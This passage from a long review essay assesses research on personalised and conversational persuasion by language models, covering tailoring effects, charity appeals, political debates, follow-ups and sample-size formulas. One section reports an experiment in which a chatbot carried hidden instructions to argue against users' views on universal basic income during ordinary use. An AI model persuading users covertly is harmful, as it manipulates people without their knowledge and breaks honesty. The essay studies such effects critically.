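| Outcome | Ratings, stated willingness to pay | Ratings | Support for a position |

The studies used different facts about people, different comparisons and different outcomes, so they cannot show whether personality is a better basis for tailoring than demographics. A study would have to test both against the same generic message with the same measure of attitude. The contrast between simple and rich information is also less sharp than it sounds, because Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT only one trait for each person when they compared personalised with generic advertisements. They had tried fuller profiles, but the model wrote one sentence for each trait.

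OpenAI has since replaced all the models in these experiments with much stronger ones, which may be better at working out what a given reader cares about. They will also write better generic messages, though, and a campaign deciding whether to collect personal data needs to know how much tailoring adds to a message's persuasiveness.

### Charity appeals and real donations

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured behaviour in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six Twitter-style posts on one page, from six real cancer charities. They could keep a ten-cent bonus or give any part of it to the charities. They also marked each post "Like", "Neutral" or "Dislike" and rated how persuasive it was.

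The researchers sorted participants into 24 profiles by age group, gender, political leaning and whether they were religious. Each participant saw three posts by human writers (one tailored, one generic and one falsely tailored) and three of the same kinds by GPT-4.5. The falsely tailored posts addressed people with the opposite characteristics, so a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman saw a post meant for an older, right-leaning, religious man. Participants did not know who had written the posts or that some were tailored.

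In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, but they received a larger share of donors' gifts than falsely tailored posts, by 3.8 percentage points. In the second experiment, tailored posts raised significantly more money than either generic or falsely tailored ones. The table shows the averages from the second experiment, with likes scored from −1 to 1 and persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

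| Outcome | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus given to each post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Likes, GPT-4.5 posts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Likes, human posts | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Persuasiveness, GPT-4.5 posts | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness, human posts | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

Across human and GPT-4.5 posts combined, the advantage of tailored posts over generic ones was about a quarter of a cent per post, or 0.12 standard deviations. For the GPT-4.5 posts alone, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers found no sign that tailoring worked differently for human and machine writers, so the combined result is more reliable, but the evidence about the model's own tailoring is weaker than that result suggests.

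Caffier and colleagues think tailoring did better in the second experiment because the writers knew their readers. In the first, 16 students trained in behavioural science wrote for all kinds of people. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. This might explain an improvement in the human posts but not in the GPT-4.5 posts, which were the same in both experiments. With effects this small, the difference between the experiments could also be due to chance.

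The design is better suited to showing which charities people favoured than whether tailoring makes them more generous. Every participant saw all three kinds of post and divided one small bonus, so a charity with a tailored post could gain money that would otherwise have gone to another charity. A charity that tailored all its appeals might therefore raise less extra money than these figures suggest. The money also came from the researchers, and people may be more careful with their own.

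### Closer reading, a cue or a mismatch penalty

Although Caffier and colleagues write that their findings "concur with" the Elaboration Likelihood Model, they did not ask people how relevant the posts seemed or what they thought while reading them. All the writers were trying to be persuasive, so there was no set of weak arguments to compare with strong ones. Readers also had little to elaborate on, since GPT-4.5's posts averaged 36 words, including a request for money.

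The match could instead have worked as a cue. A religious reader might like a charity because its post sounds like her own community, and give without considering how it would use her money. Caffier and colleagues mention social identity theory, in which signs of a shared group increase trust. Tailoring raised likes for the human-written posts from 0.34 to 0.43, which offers some support for this explanation. But it did not significantly change likes for the GPT-4.5 posts, whose persuasiveness ratings were almost identical with and without tailoring.

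The flat ratings are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that people read more closely. If readers had read the tailored GPT-4.5 posts more carefully and found good reasons in them, they should presumably have rated them as more convincing. People may have chosen where to give by a standard that the ratings didn't measure, such as whether a cause felt like theirs. Whatever the reason, the mismatch between donations and ratings is a reason for caution about the 2024 studies that relied on ratings alone.

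A mismatch penalty explains the ratings of the GPT-4.5 posts better than either account does. In both experiments, people rated falsely tailored posts as less persuasive than generic ones, while accurate tailoring brought no gain. The donations in the second experiment don't fit this pattern, because falsely tailored posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones. The tailored posts' lead over generic ones there was a real gain, whatever produced it. (The paper's discussion of that experiment describes the false posts as doing worse than the generic ones, which is true of the likes and ratings of the GPT-4.5 posts but not of the donations.)

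Language models can also write effective cues without knowing anything about the reader. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones 59 per cent of the time when both used general persuasion techniques. The preference was strongest for advertisements that appealed to authority or to what other people do. When the advertisements were tailored to personality, people chose the AI-made and human-made ones about equally often.

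### When tailoring displaces the argument

A tailored message can also fail because the model drops the best argument to suit the reader. Xu, Zhou and Zhao looked at this possibility in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, which reports three experiments with 618 people in China. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Participants compared the high and low versions on persuasiveness, how positive they felt about the topic afterwards, and how likely they were to act.

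Of the four combinations of topic and trait, only vaccination and conscientiousness showed a matching effect. The wording of the messages may explain why there was none for the watch. GPT-4's message for open people described the watch as "a timepiece of art" and included little about its functions, while its message for traditional people covered health data, calls and payments. Participants generally preferred the more practical version.

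The researchers then told GPT-4 to mention the same functions in both versions and vary only the style, a method they call semantic anchoring. Matching effects now appeared in nearly every comparison, and the significant ones ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the third experiment, which covered five other topics, including bottled water and disaster relief, 16 of 18 comparisons were significant. The 18 comparisons were not fully independent, because they came from three similar questions about each of six pairs of messages.

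Anchoring seems to have made matching more consistent rather than stronger. The only effect in the first experiment was 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations, larger than any effect in the second. Different people took part in each experiment, so the comparison between anchored and unanchored messages was not randomised. None of the experiments included a generic message.

Some wording did well on average whether or not it matched the reader. Participants strongly preferred a lively, extraverted style for a music festival and a warm, agreeable one for disaster relief. Xu and colleagues call these preferences topic stereotypes, and many were at least as large as the matching effects. If they are common, a writer who understands the topic may gain much of the available benefit without knowing anything about the reader. This might help explain why GPT-4's generic messages did so well in Hackenburg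 and Margetts's study. The model could use the argument with the widest appeal in those messages, whereas the instruction to tailor may have led it to use a narrower one.

The lesson for the tuition letter would be to give the model a fixed list of benefits, such as shorter waits for placements and larger bursaries, and let it adapt only the examples and tone. The nursing student would then receive every main argument even if the university had misjudged her.

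These results are consistent with the earlier evidence that matching a message to its readers can make them read more closely. But anchoring makes the arguments in the two messages more equal, and it doesn't compare strong arguments with weak ones. If a pleasant style worked only as a cue, its effect would also be easier to detect when both messages make the same case.

### The 2026 review

Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, reviewed this research and proposed classifying studies by the source and type of information about the reader, the complexity of the personalisation, and the way the message reaches people. This should make it easier to see why results differ, since a study that gives a model one personality trait tests something quite different from a study that gives it nine demographic facts.

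In the experiments that included a generic message, tailoring helped to sell a weekend in Rome but not clearly sneakers, did not help on the four political issues, and raised donations in one experiment out of two. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about the review from Teeny's business school, overstates the results of the experiments that included a generic message when it describes the common theme of existing research as individualised messages outperforming generic ones.

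The article also suggests that demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. This fits Hackenburg and Margetts's result, but the donation study found a gain using age, gender, politics and religion. The outcome, the topic and the length of the message may matter as much as the type of information. Kellogg Insight is more cautious about the current technology, describing AI as more useful for choosing who sees an advertisement than for personalising its content.

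### Inferring thought from outcomes

An experiment that records only ratings, opinions or donations can show whether a tailored message does better than a generic one. If it includes false tailoring, it can also show whether the accuracy of the tailoring matters. It cannot show that a gain came from central processing, because a match can persuade in other ways. Asking readers whether a message was convincing doesn't solve this, since they may call a letter convincing because they trust the professor who signed it.

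The absence of a gain is just as ambiguous. Imagine that tailoring makes every student read the tuition letter more closely. Those who find its arguments strong become 0.4 points more favourable, and those who find them weak become 0.6 points less favourable. If p is the share of students who find the arguments strong, the average change is:

$$0.4p - 0.6(1 - p) = p - 0.6$$

When 60 per cent of students find the arguments strong, average support doesn't change, even though everyone is thinking harder. The political experiment is therefore compatible with an increase, a decrease or no change in elaboration, although a large increase is unlikely because the tailoring was barely noticeable.

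The argument-quality test could help separate these possibilities, but researchers would have to ask the writers, human or machine, for poor arguments as well as good ones. They would also need about four times as many participants to keep the same precision, or about 2,600 people to repeat the second donation experiment.

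## Tailored and interactive conversations with AI, from 2025

Argyle and colleagues tested both conversation with AI and tailoring, and found no clear benefit from either. A news report on their work, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), gives the boldest reading of that result in its title. One might have expected a conversation to produce more elaboration than a letter, and therefore more persuasion, because someone who has to reply can hardly ignore the arguments. If the nursing student could argue about the tuition rise with a chatbot, she would have to put her objections into words, and the chatbot could answer them.

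### Messages, conversations and interviews

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with Americans, one about immigration (1,862 people) and one about teachers' social and political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Participants answered three questions about the policy and gave details such as their age, religion, income and party. GPT-4 then argued against their position in one of four ways, or talked about board games as a control. Afterwards, participants answered the three questions again.

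| Group | What GPT-4 did | Knew the participant's background |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one persuasive message | No |
| Tailored message | Wrote one message for this participant | Yes |
| Direct conversation | Argued its case over six turns | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Asked questions over six turns | Yes |
| Two control groups | Wrote or chatted about board games | No |

Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in these interviews, because people often argue back when someone challenges a firm belief.

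Argyle and colleagues predicted that the generic message would persuade least, followed by the tailored message, the direct conversation and the motivational interview. But the first three had similar effects, and the interview often had the weakest effect, with no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Compared with the two control groups combined, the treatments generally moved attitudes about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards GPT-4's position. The treatments also did not differ significantly among people who started out liberal, conservative or neutral on the issue.

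The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between treatments. Argyle and colleagues consider smaller differences too small to matter much to theories of tailoring and elaboration. But 1.5 points is nearly half the effect of a typical treatment, so the researchers would probably have missed the difference if a tailored message had been a quarter more persuasive than a generic one.

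They concluded that the two theories may be "in need of replacement or at least revision". They add that their results fit earlier work in which the quality of a message's content mattered more than tailoring or elaboration.

They also urged caution, because they had tried only one set of facts about participants and one way of encouraging elaboration. Facts that are harder to obtain might make tailoring more effective. Conversations that are face to face, repeated over time or aimed at more motivated people might produce results closer to what the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts. In that case, they argued, researchers should explain why those approaches work when the more common ones do not.

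### From conversation to thinking

These results suggest that a campaign with a good generic message would gain little from adding demographic details or a short chat. Treating them as evidence against the Elaboration Likelihood Model assumes that people in the conversations thought harder about the arguments than people who read a single message.

The article reports no thought listing or other measure that could check this. Participants rated how persuasive the treatment was and how confident they felt in their views, but neither rating measures how much they thought. They had to complete six turns to continue the survey, but they could have done so with little thought, for example by typing "I see your point" each time. People who only read a message attacking their position on immigration may also have thought hard about it. If both groups thought equally hard about similar arguments,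 the model predicts that they would be about equally persuaded.

Even if the conversations did make people think more, the model wouldn't predict more persuasion in every case, because extra thinking helps only strong arguments. Argyle and colleagues could not apply the argument-quality test because they asked GPT-4 only for the best case it could make. People may also resist strong arguments when an issue touches their values, as immigration does for many Americans. Argyle and colleagues cite research in which closer scrutiny of political messages sometimes increased resistance. The model therefore doesn't imply their predicted order of which techniques work best, though that order is a reasonable guess.

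The researchers checked that the groups heard similar arguments. GPT-4o summarised the core argument of each participant's text in one sentence, and the researchers compared the summaries by meaning. Apart from the expected divide between liberal and conservative positions, the summaries from the different treatments overlapped heavily. This makes it less likely that the conversations failed because GPT-4 made different arguments in them. But a one-sentence summary leaves out the supporting evidence, which accounts for much of an argument's strength.

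The motivational interviews are especially hard to interpret as a test of the central route. GPT-4 offered no new arguments, so participants had to rely on what they already knew. Someone who favours tighter borders and thinks carefully about why may mostly remember reasons for that view. The interviews could therefore have made participants think hard without persuading them much.

The design also has a confound. GPT-4 knew the participant's background in both kinds of conversation but not when it wrote the generic message, so comparing either conversation with that message changes both the interaction and what GPT-4 knew. Comparing the direct conversation with the tailored message is cleaner, because GPT-4 had the background in both. The confound would matter most if interaction and tailoring had opposite effects that cancelled out.

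Finally, the study did not vary personal relevance. Immigration policy had the same consequences for participants regardless of which treatment they received. GPT-4 also had instructions not to mention their personal details explicitly, so they may not have noticed that the message was tailored to them. Participants rated the importance of the topic beforehand, but the article does not break down its results by those ratings. Even such a breakdown could not separate the effect of relevance from the effects of knowledge or firmer views.

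These objections defend the model as Petty and Cacioppo stated it, but they are a much weaker defense of the popular version, in which a personal or interactive message persuades more because it engages people. Argyle and colleagues tested that version fairly and found little support for it.

### What a conversation adds

Another set of experiments did find that conversations persuade more than messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues. In two of its three experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did.

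The conflict with Argyle and colleagues is smaller than it looks. If a message moves people by 3 points and a conversation is about 50% more persuasive, the conversation adds 1.5 points, which is close to the smallest difference their experiments could reliably detect. The British conversations also lasted longer, averaging seven turns and nine minutes, while the American treatments took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

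The British participants could leave after two turns without losing their basic pay, so the fact that they stayed suggests they were interested. But it doesn't show that thinking caused the extra persuasion, because a longer conversation also lets the model say more. The most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried was telling the model to provide facts and evidence. A person who hears twenty claims in nine minutes may weigh each one, or may only be impressed by the number. Petty and Cacioppo faced the same ambiguity when they compared nine arguments with three. To separate the effect of interaction from the effect of information, researchers would need to give some people all the claims from a conversation as a single text.

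In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, tailoring increased the effect of a conversation by an average of 0.43 points across all methods (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without tailoring moved opinions by 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5 per cent. No method of tailoring added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and prompting increased it by as much as 27 per cent.

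The study by Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a gain of 0.43 points, so its failure to find a benefit from tailoring is consistent with the British result. Both results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from the kinds of information these studies used.

A chatbot may have less need for a profile because people tell it about themselves during the conversation. Once the nursing student says that she cannot take on more shifts, the chatbot has perhaps the most useful fact about her and can respond to it without knowing her age or course in advance. A conversation that researchers call generic may already contain some tailoring, so any extra benefit from a profile will look smaller than it would in a comparison of two letters.

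Models do not always use such openings well. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, OpenAI's o3 had to persuade a bot that changed its choice only when it learned the right facts. o3 excelled when it could see what the bot knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Yet it was better than human persuaders at persuading human participants. A model may not need an accurate understanding of its listeners to persuade them, though models newer than o3 may be better at gaining one.

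### A debate in which tailoring helped

The best-known result in favour of tailored conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers arranged ten-minute written debates for 900 Americans on 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

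When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two humans without such facts. The confidence interval was wide, from 26 to 161 per cent. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than humans. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they received the same facts.

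Most of the 81 per cent increase is not clearly due to tailoring, because that comparison also replaces a human with GPT-4. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the facts, where the published figures imply that the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by about 49 per cent (p = 0.04). With 150 debates in each group, this is real but fairly weak evidence, and it should not outweigh the much smaller effect in the British experiments.

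Tailoring could also have a different effect in a debate than in ordinary persuasion. Participants had to defend their assigned side whatever they believed, and people can persuade themselves of a position by arguing for it. In every condition except tailored GPT-4, participants tended to finish more favourable to the side they had defended. Tailoring may therefore have worked partly by preventing this self-persuasion.

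Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored arguments. They suspect GPT-4 raised different issues when it tailored its arguments, but say it is still unclear why it succeeded. If they are right, the tailoring was content matching, which can persuade people more without making them think harder.

The effect may have been larger here than in the British conversations because the AI's arguments were shorter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right issue could matter a great deal. In a nine-minute conversation, a model can raise several issues, and the person's replies can show which one interests them. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the length of tailored and generic arguments in the same experiment.

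Tailored GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human opponents on topics about which people held weak or moderate opinions. On topics with strong opinions, the estimated advantage was 64 per cent, but the interval, from −15 to 216 per cent, is too wide to show that tailoring fails when opinions are strong. The comparison is also weak evidence about personal relevance, because the researchers classified topics by the average opinions of 60 other people. A participant's own stake in a topic could have been quite different.

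Elections give a more realistic test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland discuss candidates or a ballot measure with language models. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that tailoring looked like the most effective strategy when the conversations were analysed afterwards. When Lin and colleagues included a group without tailoring, the difference was not significant. The models may have tailored their replies most when the conversation was already going well, so a correlation between tailoring and persuasion could not show that tailoring was responsible.

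The Polish experiment randomly removed tailoring from some conversations. This made no significant difference to which candidate people said they would vote for, but it did affect how likely supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, said they were to vote. A tailored conversation in Trzaskowski's favour raised that likelihood by 4.4 points, and the effect was 5.2 points weaker without tailoring. Supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki, showed no such benefit. Perhaps tailoring helps to mobilise people who already agree, but the result appeared in only one of two camps, among several outcomes and strategies, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

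### Whether the change lasts

If conversations with AI persuade people through the central route, their effects should last. Several researchers have recontacted people after such conversations and usually found that part of the effect remained.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable account initially improved attitudes towards social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect had fallen to 0.101 three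 weeks later.

| Topic of conversation | Time to follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Political issues in the United Kingdom | One month | 36–42% |
| Candidates and a ballot measure | More than a month | About a third |
| Social media | Three weeks | About 60% |

These figures fit central processing, since a change that came only from liking a chatbot's manner might be expected to fade quickly. They do not establish it, because the model does not say that attitudes formed from cues disappear within a month. Some of the effect could come from each route. If c is the share of the initial change that came from the central route, the share r that remains later is:

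$$r = s_c c + s_p(1 - c)$$

Here s_c and s_p are the shares of centrally and peripherally formed change that survive. Suppose 40 per cent of the total effect remains after a month. If 60 per cent of central change and 30 per cent of peripheral change survive, a third of the original effect came from the central route. If the survival rates are 45 and 10 per cent, about 86 per cent did. The follow-up studies measured only the total that remained, not the two survival rates, so their results can't show how much of the original effect came from the central route.

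People can also keep an opinion for reasons unrelated to how they formed it. The nursing student might accept a claim about placements because the chatbot sounds knowledgeable, and still believe it a month later because she has heard nothing that contradicts it. She might also remember her previous answer and repeat it to be consistent.

A stronger test would use the method from Cárdaba and colleagues' research on prejudice to compare how long attitudes last when people think more or less during conversations with AI. Researchers would also have to compare how quickly the effects of tailored and generic conversations fade, because the overall persistence figures cannot show whether tailoring makes attitudes last longer.

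Argyle and colleagues suggested that repeated contact might produce results more favourable to the Elaboration Likelihood Model than a single conversation. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Their convictions remained largely stable. People who enjoy thinking reported more change in their opinions, as one might expect if they examined good arguments more closely. However, participants judged their own change, and there was no comparison group that didn't talk to a language model to show how much opinions would have changed anyway.

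### The same arguments in the reader's own terms

A tailored conversation can persuade by offering different arguments, so it is a poor test of whether a personal framing matters. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

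Participants then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared arguments in every condition to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half of them, the assistant said it was relating these arguments to their work, studies or hobbies, then explained them with analogies and vocabulary from that background. For a nurse, it might have compared the barrier's sensors to a bedside monitor. Hawkins and colleagues call this technique contextualization. The assistant also used either a neutral tone or a warm one with greetings, praise and emojis.

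The neutral assistant without personal framing reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding the participant's background while keeping the tone neutral made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale (p = 0.03), and adding warmth alone had a similar effect. With both, the assistant was only 3.6 points less persuasive than with neither, and that difference was not significant. The result is therefore evidence against personal framing only when the tone is neutral.

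Participants rated the assistant as more personalised, so they clearly noticed the framing. A failure to notice it therefore can't explain the result, as it might in the experiments of Argyle and colleagues. But a nurse could notice that an explanation mentions nursing without finding a flood budget relevant. The city was imaginary, so its budget had no consequences for a nurse in Britain, however familiar the analogies were. Yazan and colleagues did not ask how relevant the answers seemed, and they list this among the study's limitations.

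One possible reason for the loss is dilution. The framed answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words gave no information about the budget itself. Earlier research suggests that irrelevant information can reduce the effect of relevant information, so an analogy may have made the argument seem weaker.

The framing may also have looked like an attempt to persuade. Participants might have wondered why an assistant discussing flood barriers kept bringing up their job. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this could have made the assistant seem less accurate. Participants trusted the plain assistant's competence slightly more than that of the others, but the difference was not significant. Those in the framed conditions also learned before the study that the assistant would use their background, which may have made them more alert to the framing.

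Warmth may have changed the result because personal references seemed odd from an impersonal assistant and more natural from a friendly one. Dilution alone does not explain the difference between tones, because the framing added the same number of words in both but lowered persuasion only in the neutral one. When the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, framing and warmth no longer had significant effects on their own, but their interaction remained. Since the framing itself changed length and readability, that adjustment could have removed part of the framing's real effect.

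The Elaboration Likelihood Model suggests two more explanations. The framing might have made people think harder about arguments that were weak, since the assistant offered opinions without factual evidence. Or the analogies might have distracted people from arguments they would otherwise have found convincing. The study used only one set of arguments, so it cannot tell these explanations apart.

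The size of the loss is also uncertain. The study could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than the one it found, and estimates that just reach significance in such studies tend to be too high. The framing did not detectably change what people decided. In every version, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

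### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all these studies, the researchers arranged a conversation about the chosen topic. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may never raise that topic. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in real political settings.

Velez and colleagues studied this with their own chatbot, which had features such as web search and voice input. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, let them use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version,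 and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about the policy per conversation | 54 | 212 |

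The open conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden persuasion had a barely statistically significant effect on the overall attitude scale, and the change of one percentage point was not significant. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of that size might still matter in a very close election.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy connected with everyday concerns about money and work. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, the chatbot had still not mentioned the policy to 40 per cent of the covert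 group, and the policy had come up in about 3.4 per cent of that group's conversations.

The rarity of covert persuasion does not fully explain its weak effect. Among people who encountered the chatbot's argument because they were assigned to the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift more.

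Low elaboration could account for this. A person who wants help with a household budget has little reason to think hard about a passing remark on basic income. But the covert remarks were also much shorter than the open conversation, so they contained less persuasive material. Velez and colleagues did not measure thinking, and they compared hidden persuasion with no persuasion, rather than tailored arguments with generic ones. Their experiment shows that the conditions of a survey experiment seldom arise in ordinary use, but it cannot show how those conditions would affect elaboration.

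A company could make its chatbot raise a topic more often, but users might object. Even with the restrained instructions, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

If the nursing student instead asked a chatbot whether she could afford next year's fees, she would have raised the subject herself and would have a reason to examine the answer. The field experiment provides the least evidence about conversations of this kind. They seem to be uncommon in politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from September 2026 in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They expect the people who do bring up politics to be unusually engaged, and therefore among the hardest to persuade.

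## Studies that measured relevance and thinking directly, 2025 and 2026

In an experiment reported in *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, Tori Simenec, Salma Ibrahim and Gail Ferguson showed advertisements to Somali American adolescents, asked how well the advertisements fitted them, and had them list their thoughts. The tailored advertisements seemed more relevant, but the adolescents who saw them did not list reliably more thoughts.

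### Tailored videos and listed thoughts

The advertisements were one-minute videos for an online programme that teaches teenagers to look critically at food advertising. ChatGPT drafted the scripts, the researchers made the videos with AI tools, and a team of five Somali Americans, two of them teenagers, helped refine them. The 230 participants were aged 11 to 19. Each saw one randomly chosen video, either culturally tailored or similar to the health messages these teenagers usually see online. Both kinds had separate versions for younger and older viewers.

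The table shows how cultural tailoring affected each outcome. The published effects appear to be in the units of each scale, so the last column gives each effect divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Overall average | Effect of cultural tailoring | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived relevance (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Liking (1 to 9) | 6.73 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Intention to use the programme (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
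| Number of thoughts listed | 1.49 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The effects on relevance and liking were statistically significant, the effect on intentions was borderline (p = 0.05), and the effect on thoughts was not significant. Matching the video to the viewer's age made no reliable difference to any of these four outcomes.

If relevance persuades people by making them think, those who find a message more relevant should generally have more thoughts about it. In this study, the correlation between relevance and the number of thoughts teenagers wrote down about the video was only 0.084. Relevance correlated much more strongly with liking the video (0.56) and intending to use the programme (0.49). The number of thoughts had almost no correlation with intentions (−0.008).

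These figures also give a rough idea of how much extra thinking to expect. A correlation of 0.084 means that each additional point of relevance went with about 0.15 more thoughts, and tailoring raised relevance by 0.23 points:

$$0.23 \times 0.084 \times \frac{1.34}{0.76} \approx 0.03$$

The fraction uses the standard deviations of the two measures to convert the correlation into thoughts per point of relevance. If tailoring increased thinking only through relevance, it would produce about one extra thought per 30 viewers. The true effect could be larger, because a count of one or two thoughts is a noisy measure and noise weakens correlations.

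The study does not support the idea that tailoring increases elaboration, but it is too small to be strong evidence against it. If half the participants saw each kind of video, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of tailoring runs from about 0.2 fewer thoughts to 0.5 more, or −0.17 to 0.35 standard deviations. That range includes an effect as large as the one on relevance.

### What the teenagers were rating and writing

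The relevance questions were mostly about cultural fit. One item was "The people in the videos *looked* like me or someone in my community." This differs considerably from personal relevance in the exam experiment, because the programme would have been equally useful to a teenager whichever video she saw. The results therefore bear on the broader claim that a link to almost any aspect of the self can increase thinking, but have little to do with the original claim about consequences.

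The videos also differed in more than their cultural content. The researchers based the ordinary scripts on focus groups' descriptions of the health messages teenagers usually see, so they included features such as exaggerated language and testimonials. The tailored scripts gave evidence for their claims and used motivational language. A viewer could have preferred the tailored video because it exaggerated less. In Elaboration Likelihood Model terms, the tailored video may have had better arguments as well as a better fit, which makes it harder to attribute the gains in liking and intentions to relevance.

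Simenec and colleagues suggest that the Elaboration Likelihood Model may not suit adolescents, whose ability to process information is still developing, and they cite earlier research on young people with similar results. This is possible, but the study provides little evidence for it. It had no adult comparison group, and the correlation between age and the number of thoughts was only 0.094, so older teenagers wrote barely more thoughts than younger ones.

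A simpler explanation is that the answers were short. Participants listed an average of 1.49 thoughts (SD = 1.34), so many probably wrote one or none. The undergraduates in the razor experiment listed even fewer, and their lists showed no effect of relevance, although the argument-quality test did show one. When people write almost nothing, researchers can't use the number of thoughts to tell who examined the arguments and who ignored them.

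Counting also treats all thoughts alike. A viewer who wrote "nice colours", "the music is annoying" and "is that Minneapolis?" would score three without having considered the programme, while one who wrote "I always fall for crisp adverts, so this might help" would score one. Simenec and colleagues recommend that future research consider the quality of thoughts as well as their number. Coding each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral would distinguish these two viewers. A simple count would also have missed the effect of tailoring in Kreuter and colleagues' weight-loss study.

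### How many people such a test needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is approximately:

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of the usual threshold for significance (1.96) and the margin needed for 80 per cent power (0.84). With 115 people in each group, d is about 0.37, or half a thought in this study. Tailoring would have had to lengthen the average list of thoughts by about a third for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

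The argument-quality test requires many more people. If c is the expected contrast in standard deviations, each of the four groups needs:

$$n = \frac{4 \times 2.8^2}{c^2}$$

The table applies this formula to the contrasts from Johnson and Eagly's 1989 meta-analysis, and to a contrast of 0.2.

| Expected contrast | Basis | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | Outcome-relevant studies by the Ohio State researchers | 25 | 100 |
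| 0.57 | All outcome-relevant studies | 97 | 388 |
| 0.20 | A small effect | 784 | 3,136 |
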